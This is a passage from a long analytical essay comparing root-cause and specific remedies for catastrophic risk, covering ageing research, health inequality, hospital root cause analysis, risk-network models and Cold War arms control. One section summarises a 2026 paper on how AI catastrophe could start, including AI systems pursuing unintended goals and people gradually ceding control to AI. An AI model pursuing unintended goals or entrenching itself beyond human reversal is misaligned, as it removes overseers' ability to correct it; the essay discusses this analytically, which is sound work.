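| Less heart disease | 25% fewer new cases | 36.6 |
| Slower ageing | Risk of death, disability and major chronic diseases falls by 1.25% for each year lived past 50 | 38.0 |

Slower ageing adds 2.2 years of life, twice as much as the progress on cancer. It also leaves 15% more elderly Americans free of disability in 2060 than the baseline, while the other two scenarios barely change that number. Goldman and colleagues valued the benefit of slower ageing at $7.1 trillion over 50 years.

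Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Under slower ageing, a 70-year-old's risk of every major disease falls by 25%, and a 90-year-old's by 50%. Each of the other scenarios reduces the risk of only one disease, by 25%. Their gains add up to 1.9 years, and doing both would probably add slightly more, because some people saved from one disease would otherwise die of the other. So in this model, two successful programmes against single diseases would achieve nearly as much as slower ageing.

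Goldman and colleagues also left out the cost of the research and its chance of success, as they acknowledge, so their results concern importance and not tractability. Slower ageing is worth twice as much as the progress on cancer. Ageing research is therefore at least as good a use of money if a dollar spent on it buys at least half as much progress towards its goal as a dollar spent on cancer, but the model cannot show whether it does.

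Comparing published values doesn't help either. Philipson and colleagues put the value of eliminating cancer deaths at $197 trillion over 35 years, almost 28 times Goldman and colleagues' figure for slower ageing. But Philipson's group assumed complete success and valued a year of life at $580,000, while Goldman's group assumed a modest slowing and valued it at $100,000.

### The record of each approach

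Treating and preventing particular diseases has worked well. According to Philipson and colleagues, the American death rate from heart disease fell about 66% between 1970 and 2022. The cancer death rate rose until about 1991, then fell 32% by 2019.

Nobody has shown that a drug slows ageing in people. Leslie (2026), in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, reports that no treatment for ageing has ever gone through rigorous testing and won approval. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, lengthens the lives of mice even when started late in life. It has not yet shown clear anti-ageing effects in people, according to *Long‐Term Post‐Mitotic Culture of Human Fibroblasts*, a laboratory study of ageing cells. Grycan, Zyśk and colleagues (2026), in *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, reviewed the main candidates and found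 that several, such as statins, have proven benefits against particular diseases but no proven direct effect on ageing.

The News International's *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds* (2026) describes a more hopeful result. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib for a fatal lung disease. After 12 weeks on the drug, 43 patients looked younger on six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age. Lower estimates may not mean that the patients will live longer.

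Neglect explains some of the gap. America's National Cancer Institute spends more than $7 billion a year on research, while seven teams will share at most the $144 million in Leslie's title. About ten years ago, researchers proposed a trial to test whether metformin, a diabetes drug, delays cancer, heart disease and dementia together. *Silencing without clearing*, a 2026 review, says the trial still has no funding and has not enrolled anyone.

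The treatments are also hard to test. Regulators usually approve drugs for a specific disease, and Leslie explains that a trial to show that people live longer could take 20 years. The seven teams are therefore looking for a marker that reliably predicts later health and changes quickly. One team plans to give rapamycin and two other approved drugs to healthy people in their 60s.

In the almost 50 years since Keyfitz called ageing the proper target, the gains have come from elsewhere. A funder in 1977 who had put all their money into ageing research because ageing was the deeper cause would have missed some of medicine's greatest successes. This doesn't show that Keyfitz was wrong about the cause, or that ageing research is a bad investment now.

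Some of those successes did come from tackling a shared cause. Philipson and colleagues credit the fall in heart disease partly to less smoking, and smoking also causes cancer. Yet smoking is specific enough for governments to tax and for people to give up. Funders could look for causes of catastrophe that are also both shared and specific. For example, a reliable communication line between two countries' military commands might stop a false missile alarm or a malfunctioning AI system from starting a war, even if the countries remained rivals.

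### Social conditions as a fundamental cause

The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed a root cause to explain why poorer people tend to die younger. In their theory, money, knowledge, power and social connections are flexible resources that people can use against almost any threat to their health. People with more of these resources benefit first from new tests and treatments, so the gap between rich and poor persists even as particular risks disappear. *Beyond Behaviour*, a paper on alcohol and inequality, says social conditions put people "at risk of risks".

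This resembles Diego's whack-a-mole argument, but Link and Phelan explain how the same cause can keep acting through new risks, and researchers can test their explanation. If flexible resources matter, the social gap should be wider for deaths that people know how to prevent, such as those from lung cancer, than for deaths they don't know how to prevent, such as those from brain cancer.

*No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* reports that several studies have found this pattern. Across the whole Italian population, *Socioeconomic inequalities in avoidable mortality in Italy* found that education made more difference to avoidable deaths than to unavoidable ones. Italy's national health service is open to everyone, so access to care alone can't explain the gap. Education also made more difference to deaths that prevention could have avoided than to deaths that treatment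 could have avoided.

The study of monks tested the theory in another way. Monks in the same community have much the same food, housing and medical care, so if unequal resources cause unequal health, the usual health gap should disappear among them. According to the study's title, it did. But monks choose their way of life and share many habits as well as resources, so the result could have other explanations.

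The comparison of preventable and less preventable deaths has a similar weakness. Lung cancer is preventable mainly because smoking causes most of it. If poorer people smoked more only because more of their friends did, and not because they had fewer resources, researchers would still see the pattern that Link and Phelan predict. Poor health can also cause low status, for example when a sick child misses years of school.

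Some findings fit the theory less well. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* cites evidence that the gap is widest for deaths that behaviour change could prevent, and narrower for those that medical care or injury prevention could. Resources should help with all three. *Educational Disparities in Preventable Deaths*, a comparison of Mexico and Spain, notes that the gap tends to shrink at older ages, when most people have illnesses that money and knowledge could help them manage. A defender of the theory could reply that many of the poorest and frailest people have already died by then.

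Even if Link and Phelan are right, their theory explains the gap in death rates between groups, not the total number of deaths. A vaccine can save rich and poor alike and leave the gap as wide as before. The funder wants to reduce total risk, and the theory gives no reason to think specific remedies fail to reduce it. Diego needs the stronger claim that whenever people remove one danger, the same cause produces another just as large.

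### What hospitals do with root causes

Hospitals adopted root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required an analysis after the most serious accidents. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from one large American hospital between 2001 and 2008. Investigators had proposed remedies in 106 of them.

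The most common remedies were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders about existing policy (15.2%). In one case, a patient received a lung scan meant for another patient on the ward with the same surname, and the investigators' solution was to remind staff how to identify patients. Safety engineers prefer to design a hazard out of the system or, failing that, to guard against it physically, and they regard warnings as the weakest option, but Kellogg and colleagues found few design changes. Surgical teams kept leaving objects such as sponges inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case.

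*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar failure. A surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, one brought by an assistant, and that the staff's double check had failed. The hospital made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

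Peerally and colleagues first object that the name "root cause analysis" suggests an accident has one cause, or very few. Asking "why" repeatedly tends to produce a simple chain of events, which hides other contributors and how they interact. Investigators also have only 45 days in the United States and 60 in Britain, and they may stop at a cause that suits everyone involved. Hospitals don't control some of the people who could fix the problem, such as equipment manufacturers. Hospitals carry out an estimated 45% to 70% of recommendations.

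It is harder to tell whether the analyses have reduced harm. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare*, a systematic review, says that the number of serious accidents has not fallen, but that hospitals may be reporting more of them. The review treats the recurrence of similar accidents as a better measure, and cites 60 operations on the wrong part of the body or the wrong patient in the Netherlands between 2014 and 2016. But without an earlier rate for comparison, that number doesn't show whether such accidents have become less common.

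*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, another review, found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence. In one study, managers rated 84% of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better, but they were judging changes at their own hospitals. Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trial of root cause analysis. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the method often leads to weak remedies, but poor evidence about how it affects patients.

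These critics still want hospitals to look for deeper causes. Peerally and colleagues recommend studying many accidents together, which might show that a badly designed product is causing mistakes in many hospitals. An investigator studying one accident could easily miss that. This is a good argument for looking for shared causes, provided the search finds something people can redesign.

### What carries over to catastrophic risk

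The hospitals' experience with weak remedies probably applies to catastrophic risk. An investigator who blames human error tends to recommend training, and a writer who blames an immature culture may likewise recommend education and awareness. A DNA-making machine that blocks dangerous sequences is more like a design change, because it works even with careless or malicious users. Before paying for work on a root cause, a funder should ask whether the remedy would still work if people behaved no better than they do now.

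The finding that curing cancer adds little to life expectancy applies much less well to civilisations. Keyfitz's *H* is low for people because their risk of death rises steeply with age. If a civilisation instead faced the same risk every century, removing a cause of 18% of that risk would extend its expected survival by 22%, compared with 3% for the men in Keyfitz's example. Dealing with one danger at a time would then achieve much more than it does in medicine.

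Those who expect technology to keep producing worse dangers believe, in effect, that civilisation's risk rises over time, as a person's risk of death rises with age. If they are right, removing one danger would add less time than it would if the risk were not rising, and slowing the rise would be especially valuable, as slowing ageing would be. But a remedy would have that value only if it changed how fast the risk grows. A one-time cut in the risk would do less. For American men in 1964, a 1% cut in death rates at every age would have raised life expectancy by only 0.2%.

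The greatest difference is that medicine can run repeated trials, whereas nobody can run trials on civilisations. Researchers know that ageing contributes to many diseases because they have watched billions of people grow old, and they can slow ageing in mice and observe the effects. Even so, they don't have a drug proven to slow it in people.

Substitute measures are a problem in both fields, but a much worse one for catastrophic risk. Someone who funds talks between American and Chinese officials can count meetings or ask whether the officials trust each other more, much as doctors read an ageing clock. Doctors can eventually check whether people with younger readings live longer, but nobody can check in the same way whether greater trust between officials prevents the end of civilisation, because civilisation has never ended.

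## What studies of interacting risks have found

Epidemics, wars and financial crashes happen often enough for researchers to study how one leads to another. When several crises arrive together, they may have a single cause, or the first may have set off the others. People often suspect a single cause.

Researchers who study polycrises distinguish stresses, which build up over years and make a system worse at absorbing shocks, from triggers, the sudden events that then push it into crisis. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had traded huge amounts of securities that few people understood, many backed by overpriced houses, and had come to depend on one another to stay solvent. These were stresses, and the collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Stresses are usually easier to predict than triggers, so a funder has more time to work on them.

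Crises in different systems, such as food, health and finance, can then affect one another in three main ways:

- *Common stress:* one slow pressure weakens several systems. An ageing population, for example, strains both hospitals and government budgets.
- *Domino effect:* a crisis in one system causes or worsens a crisis in another.
- *Feedback:* two crises keep making each other worse. A pandemic fills the hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals let the disease spread further.

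Only a common stress resembles the shared cause that root-cause writers look for. In the other two kinds of interaction, a funder may be able to protect the second system without addressing the cause of the first crisis.

### The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and food prices

World food prices reached a record in March 2022, two years into the Covid-19 pandemic and a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Several links between these crises are fairly clear, and they differ in type.

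| Link | Type | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic disrupted supplies, and emergency government spending added to inflation | Domino effect | Reserves of essential goods |
| The invasion blocked grain exports from Ukraine | Domino effect | Safe passage for grain ships |
| The war and sanctions made natural gas more expensive, and makers of nitrogen fertiliser need gas | Domino effect | Other sources of fertiliser |
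| Climate change damages harvests and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals that carry viruses | Common stress | Lower emissions |
| Dear food leaves poor families less to spend on school or business, so they stay poor and the next price rise hurts them more | Feedback | Cash for poor families when prices rise |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy and food supplies at the same time, so it was a common cause of those two crises. But it was a single event, whereas root-cause writers mean a lasting condition that produces many events. Such a condition is hard to find here. Rivalry between Russia and the West may help explain the war, but not the COVID-19 pandemic. Climate change puts pressure on harvests and may make new epidemics more likely, but it had little to do with the invasion.

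In July 2022, the United Nations and Turkey partly contained one effect of the war in Ukraine by brokering a deal that let ships carry grain out of Ukrainian ports while the fighting continued. The deal counts against a strict reading of the claim, common among polycrisis researchers, that entangled crises cannot be resolved individually and need a joint solution. It also shows the weakness of leaving the cause alone, because it depended on the consent of Russia, which was still at war and withdrew a year later.

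### Asking people which risks connect

Such a table depends on its compiler's judgement and doesn't show how strong each link is. Two organisations have tried to improve on this by surveying many people. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, 1,302 people answered a survey in August and September 2025, and 934 answered the questions about links. About 38% of respondents worked in business and 24% in academia. Each person saw ten risks chosen at random from a list of 33 and, for each, picked up to five others it would probably trigger. If everyone completed the task, about 280 people judged each risk. Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year in a row, closely followed by economic downturn.

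The United Nations (2024) ran a similar survey between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111 responses from 136 countries. About three-quarters came from civil society organisations or from academics and other risk experts, though the United Nations told respondents that they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk. Each respondent saw five of 28 risks and, for each, named one other risk likely to cause it, one that would make it worse, and one likely to result from it. Geopolitical tensions were the most connected risk, and their link with large-scale war was the strongest between any two risks.

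These results support different root causes. The first fits Luke Kemp's view that domination makes societies unequal and therefore fragile, while the second fits the view that rivalry between states is the root cause. The surveys differ substantially on inequality. When the United Nations ranked risks by the strength of their connections, inequality tied for sixth, with little more than half the score of geopolitical tensions.

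The lists of risks may explain part of the difference. The United Nations defined geopolitical tensions broadly, as significant changes in power, alliances and strategic interests among nations. The World Economic Forum split much of the same subject between "geoeconomic confrontation" and "state-based armed conflict". Broad categories usually have more links than narrow ones. The United Nations also listed "biorisks", which include disease outbreaks of any origin, separately from "new pandemic". Biorisks had the third-strongest connections, but they were bound to look connected to a new pandemic, which is itself a disease outbreak.

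Risk ratings also depend on who is surveyed. Scientists who assessed risks from earlier editions of the Forum's survey generally judged them more likely and more harmful than the Forum's own respondents had.

Neither survey's ranking separates causes from effects. The World Economic Forum writes that inequality fuels other risks, but its measure of connectedness also counts links leading into inequality. Mass movement of people is one of the most connected risks on the United Nations' map, but respondents often named it as a result of something else, such as war or climate change. Resettling refugees well would do a great deal of good, but it wouldn't prevent the wars they had fled.

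Most of the risks in these surveys are also much smaller than a global catastrophe. The Forum's list includes inflation, online harms and labour shortages. Its respondents ranked economic downturn 24th out of 33 for severity over the next ten years, though it was the second most connected risk. A downturn may well lead to unemployment, debt and polarization without much changing the chance of an engineered pandemic.

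### Fitting a network to past crises

Expert opinions about how risks are linked deserve more trust if they help explain what happened. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, using 50 risks from the World Economic Forum's 2013 report, which drew on more than 1,000 experts. They searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was active in each month from 2000 to 2012, then looked for the model that best fitted this record.

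They compare the model to fires in a city. A house can catch fire on its own or from a burning neighbour, but the time it takes to rebuild doesn't depend on the neighbours. In any month, the chance that an inactive risk becomes active is:

1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)ᵏ

Here *s* is the chance that the risk starts on its own, *c* is the chance that any one active neighbour triggers it, and *k* is the number of active neighbours. Both *s* and *c* are higher for risks that the experts rated more likely. In the version that fits best, each active neighbour adds about 38% of the risk's own chance of starting. A risk with a 1% chance of starting on its own in a given month would therefore have about a 2.5% chance of starting if four neighbours were active.

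The best model with links makes the recorded history about 90 times as likely as the best model without them does, and a test of the two models suggests that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The fitted rates imply that contagion started about 60% of new crises.

However, the experts' ratings of individual risks mattered more than the links between them. Szymanski and colleagues also tried a model that allowed contagion but treated all risks as equally likely and equally contagious. It fitted much worse than the model that kept the individual ratings and had no contagion. This favours analysing risks one by one, at least to start with.

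Szymanski and colleagues fitted two models of 50 risks separately, one with links between the risks and one without. On average, about 13.8 risks are active at any time in the model with links, and about 10.8 in the model without them. The difference of three understates how many crises cutting every link would prevent, because risks start on their own two and a half times as often in the model without links, which compensates for the missing contagion. Cutting all the links in the first model without raising that rate would bring the number of active risks far below 10.8.

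In Szymanski and colleagues' model, crises spread through the links between risks, but the results give little support to the idea that crises prolong one another. When the model allowed calmer neighbours to help a risk recover sooner, the best estimate of this effect was zero.

### Why these models cannot find a root cause

The model cannot represent a shared outside cause. Suppose a long drought raises food prices in one month and drives people from their homes in the next. If the experts have linked food crises and migration, the model will treat the food crisis as a possible cause of the migration, although the drought caused both. Some of the 60% it attributes to contagion may therefore come from shared outside causes, and nobody can tell from these data how much.

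It also treats every link as running equally in both directions, so if one risk can set off another, the second can set off the first. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the most contagious risks are therefore also the most vulnerable to contagion, which makes it impossible to tell which of them lie upstream.

Severe income disparity was the most contagious risk, ahead of chronic fiscal imbalances, rising greenhouse gas emissions and water supply crises. The same four risks come first when ranked only by how likely the experts thought they were, mostly because the model assumes that likelier risks last longer, which gives them more time to spread. The contagion ranking therefore largely reflects the experts' likelihood ratings rather than how the risks interact.

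The links are a rough measure of influence between risks. Szymanski and colleagues connected two risks if even one expert had named the pair as influential, which produced 515 links, or 42% of all possible pairs. Published risk maps often draw thicker lines for links that more experts named, but giving those links more weight did not improve the fit in this study.

The list of risks also changes. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*, applied the same model to the Forum's reports from 2013 to 2017. Income disparity, the most contagious risk of 2013, was on the list in 2013 and 2014 but not in the next three years, so it could not appear on the later maps. Inequality is back at the top in 2026. A funder who followed these maps would have taken up inequality, dropped it and taken it up again, without any evidence that the world had changed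 so much.

Niu and colleagues look at where each year's network would end up if nobody changed anything. This helps show which risks need attention, but it isn't a forecast, because governments and companies do respond. Szymanski and colleagues' most alarming result has the same limitation. They simulated cascades in which no risk could start on its own, and one that began with a water supply crisis had a more than 1% chance of lasting over eight centuries, but only because the chances of contagion and recovery never changed.

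Bertolami and Elísio (2025), in *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries*, set out equations that connect events such as wars and pandemics to damage to the Earth's natural systems. In their model, if a crisis grows exponentially, the environmental damage does too. But they assume the strengths of the interactions instead of estimating them from past events, so the result shows what would follow from strong links and isn't evidence that the links are strong.

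### What a map leaves out of the decision

The break-even rule for comparing upstream and direct work depends on *f*, the share of each risk that a cause accounts for, and *x*, the fraction by which $10 million would weaken the cause. A map of causes might help the funder estimate *f*. But even a perfect map would not be enough to decide what to fund, because it contains no information about *x*.

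Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and that the chance of a global famine is 50% if the war happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of famine is then 14%, which is 9 percentage points higher than it would be with no risk of war. A grant for peace talks that cut the chance of war from 20% to 18% would lower the chance of famine by 0.9 points. A grant for food reserves that cut the chance of famine during a war from 50% to 40% would lower it by 2 points.

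The talks would also reduce the chance of war itself by two points, and with it the chance of the other damage a war would do, so they might still be the better grant. But on a risk map, both grants correspond to the same arrow from war to famine. To choose between them, the funder needs to know how likely the war is, how likely it is to cause famine, and how much each grant would change those probabilities.

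The United Nations' priorities show that the most connected risk need not be a top priority. Its report identifies 11 "global vulnerabilities", which are risks that respondents considered important and thought international institutions were not ready for. Geopolitical tensions are not among them, despite being the most connected risk and the seventh most important. Respondents rated institutions' preparedness for these tensions at 4.6 out of seven, above the average of 4.3 for all risks. That score may be too generous, given how many wars international institutions have failed to prevent. Still, it was reasonable to consider what institutions were already doing before deciding what they should do next.

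### Many causes and no root

Several scholars hold a position between the two camps. They think catastrophe usually comes from many hazards, weaknesses and failed responses acting together, so there is no single root cause to remove. But they also think a list of separate hazards leaves out much of the danger.

In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed classifying catastrophes by three features: the critical system that breaks down, how the harm spreads globally, and the failure to prevent or limit it. A human pandemic and a wheat disease damage different systems, but both can spread through trade and travel. Someone who listed hazards separately might put one under health and the other under farming, and overlook a way to slow both.

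Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that researchers concentrate too much on hazards, such as viruses and bombs, and too little on what makes societies vulnerable to them and how people respond. For example, the 2011 tsunami alone cannot explain why reactors melted down at Fukushima but not at Onagawa.

Gideon Futerman made a related argument in 2022, criticising people in effective altruism for favouring simple stories in which one great hazard kills everyone and neglecting disasters that develop through many smaller interacting failures. In 2025, Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues went further and argued that much of the risk of global catastrophe arises within the global system itself, because it produces both the hazards and the vulnerabilities.

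This position explains past disasters better than either of its rivals. A single cause could hardly explain the table of links between the pandemic, the war and food prices, and a separate report on each crisis would leave out most of those links. Ranking remedies is harder. In Szymanski and colleagues' network, each risk has direct links to about 20 others on average, and most of the remaining pairs probably have a neighbour in common. A charity could therefore draw a short path from almost any project to almost any catastrophe, and a funder could use such paths to justify whatever they already wanted to do. This is close to Ord's worry that people will drift into generic good works.

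The scholars who hold this position make different recommendations. Avin and colleagues recommend looking for features that many scenarios share, such as a means of spread or a failed safeguard. This helps set priorities because it suggests which remedies would work against more than one danger. Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse group of people to study the risks and more democratic control over decisions about them. That might prevent a small group from imposing its blind spots on everyone else, but it changes who sets the priorities without providing a way to set them. Futerman wants the field to try a wider range of methods. His advice makes the most sense for research budgets, since nobody yet knows which methods work.

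Polycrisis researchers give the most practical advice: change how systems connect. They would add buffers and firebreaks, such as communications that keep working when the power grid fails and food supplies that could survive bad harvests in several regions at once. They would also restrict the wildlife trade to make it harder for animal viruses to reach people. These measures resemble the engineers' practice of separating two pumps, and a funder can estimate the cost of each. Many are direct work described in different terms. A food reserve, for example, helps after a war, a drought or a volcanic eruption, and people can support it without agreeing on what causes wars.

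The same researchers also recommend looking for points of high leverage, where a small action could have a very large effect. Such points probably exist, because complex systems sometimes change suddenly. But the researchers say this behaviour also makes it hard for governments to predict which policies will matter, so the points are hard to find. A funder therefore has more reason to be confident in a buffer with a known purpose than in a small action that might have a very large effect.

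### Separating causes from spread

Recent work on AI shows why it helps to distinguish shared causes from cascades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides a catastrophe into the initial failure, its spread, the barriers that fail to stop it, and the loss of any realistic chance to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI system can behave dangerously, for example, does not prove that the damage would spread worldwide or that survivors could not rebuild.

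Sienicki and Sienicki identify four ways for a disaster to start: an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend, people misuse it, an organisation handles it badly, or competition leads someone to deploy it unsafely. These routes may interact, but Sienicki and Sienicki don't think this justifies reducing them to a single equation, because the routes need not share causes or call for the same safeguards. Competition, which Schmachtenberger would treat as the root cause, is one of the four.

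They also warn that failures may be correlated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. If a bank, a hospital and a power company all use one model, a flaw in it could be the common cause of failures at all three on the same day. Using models from different developers would reduce this danger, though probably by less than one might hope, since independent programmers often make the same mistakes. If only the power company's model fails, and the bank and the hospital close because they have no electricity, the failures form a cascade, and backup generators would help where using different models would not.

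The two disasters might look identical on the day, with all three institutions closed. Someone who saw only that the institutions had failed together might blame their dependence on AI in both cases and recommend the wrong remedy in one.

Some dangers fit neither pattern. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until they can't realistically take them back. This could happen without any accident to contain, so a firebreak would do little good. Society would instead have to keep institutions that can reverse the arrangement and people who know how to run things without the AI systems.

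Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, so their scheme can't rank these remedies, but the funder can use it to check a proposed grant. Blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from that path to disaster, but other paths may bypass it, so a step that many paths share is usually a better target. Strengthening the ability to restore power, food and medical care after a collapse is a good candidate for a grant, because it could help whether the collapse began with a misaligned system, a criminal or a careless company.

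## What history shows about specific and general remedies

The Cold War is a rough test of the single-root-cause view. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted more than 40 years, and people reduced several global dangers while it continued. Before and during those years, others tried to end war or to remove the atomic bomb from national control. The specific efforts have the better record, though some of their advantage comes from which cases people remember and how they define success.

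### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it, and an intensified campaign began in 1967, when the disease still infected more than 10 million people a year. An American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Health workers had tried to vaccinate whole populations, but they found they could stop outbreaks faster by finding each patient and vaccinating the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

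The intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million. It has probably saved more than 60 million lives since 1980, more than world peace would have saved over the same period. Eradication has lasted almost 50 years.

But part of the danger remained because of rivalry between countries. The Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon, even after it signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating their people. The campaign removed the natural disease but did not address the reasons a government might have for spreading it on purpose, which is the kind of gap root-cause writers warn about.

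The threat to the ozone layer came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut production, and they later agreed to end it almost entirely. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

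The treaty has also survived cheating. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019, emissions were falling again.

CFC production was a small multipolar trap, since a country that gave it up alone would have lost sales to countries that didn't. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, so staying out became the worse choice. Chemical companies kept competing, now to sell the substitutes, so the remedy didn't depend on first making them less competitive.

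Smallpox and CFCs were easier targets than weapons, however, because no government became safer by letting smallpox circulate at home or needed CFCs to deter an invasion. These successes are good evidence that rivals can cooperate when they have little to lose by it, but weaker evidence that they can cooperate on weapons or advanced AI, where each side may fear that restraint will leave it vulnerable to the other.

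### Nuclear agreements between enemies

Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, was much larger than expected and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm grew, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground, underwater and in space. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) explains that they went on testing underground to develop new weapons. Well over half of all nuclear tests took place after the ban. The ban did a great deal for public health by sharply reducing fallout, but it did very little to slow the arms race.

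The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, counts more than 2,000 explosions before the treaty, over half of them American. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them since 2017. Yet the treaty has never entered into force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

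The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those that have them promise to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might be nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty, while North Korea left it and tested a bomb three years later.

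The treaty accounts for only part of the gap between 25 and nine. Japan and West Germany had American protection, and some of the other countries on Kennedy's list might have decided that a bomb was too expensive or would provoke their neighbours. Alliances are a product of rivalry, so for Japan and West Germany the supposed root cause may have reduced one of the dangers.

Cuts in existing arsenals are a better case for the root-cause view. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates the total at 12,187 in January 2026. Most of the reduction came after relations between Washington and Moscow improved in the late 1980s. The two governments agreed to move their tests underground and to keep other countries from getting the bomb while they were still hostile, but they gave up most of their own warheads only once they feared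 each other less.

### Attempts to end war or control the bomb

Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, and Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, wanted countries to renounce war as a tool of policy. Fifteen countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed their pact in August 1928, and more than 60 eventually joined. The pact had no means of enforcement. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and the Second World War began in 1939.

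The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defend the pact, arguing that it made conquest illegal and so led other countries increasingly to refuse to recognise land taken by force. They find that states have seized territory from one another much less often since 1948 than in the century before the pact. The pact may therefore have done enormous good, but nuclear weapons, the United Nations and American power arrived at about the same time as the decline and could also explain it.

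The Baruch Plan addressed a narrower problem with an equally ambitious method. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls began.

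In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the United Nations commission on atomic energy voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The plan would have removed the means of a nuclear arms race. Its controls were meant to make trust unnecessary, but each side would have had to trust the other before those controls were in place.

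The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 argued that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start building them again as soon as war broke out. It concluded that people had to give up war itself. Most of the governments it addressed had already renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, but wars had continued.

### What each approach owed to the other

The manifesto failed to abolish war, but its call for scientists to meet had practical results. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 of them, from both sides of the Cold War, to gather in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Later meetings discussed practical questions, such as whether sealed instruments on Soviet soil could detect underground tests. Many participants advised their governments, and historians give the meetings some credit for the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 limits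 on missile defences. Nobody can say how much the meetings contributed, since governments had their own reasons to negotiate. The movement is still active, and British Pugwash's *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) covers this year's diplomacy.

Eaton's gift is the closest historical match to the funder's grant for talks between American and Chinese officials. The signatories wanted to end war, but the meetings helped produce a series of limited agreements between governments that remained enemies. If the funder's talks work the same way, their benefit will be something like a shared procedure for reporting AI accidents or laboratory leaks. The funder could ask applicants which agreements they hope to prepare, and judge them on those agreements rather than on whether rivalry declines.

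Specific programmes depended just as much on general institutions. The smallpox campaign used the WHO's staff, offices and standing with governments. The United Nations Environment Programme organised the ozone negotiations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, though much weaker than the body Baruch wanted, sends inspectors to check that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Hall describes how negotiations in Geneva on the comprehensive test ban ended in August 1996 without the required unanimity. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority was enough.

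This makes specific work look cheaper than it was. The $300 million for smallpox does not include the cost of creating the WHO or running it since 1948. Because the institutions already exist, a funder today can still treat most of that cost as paid and spend the next dollar on a programme that uses them. That would be poor advice if the institutions did not exist or were failing.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

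Some of the gains from specific treaties have eroded.

| Agreement | What it limits | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests above ground, underwater and in space | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons | In force, with 191 members |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Not in force, but no country has openly tested since 2017 |
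| New START, 2011 | American and Russian long-range weapons | Expired on 5 February |

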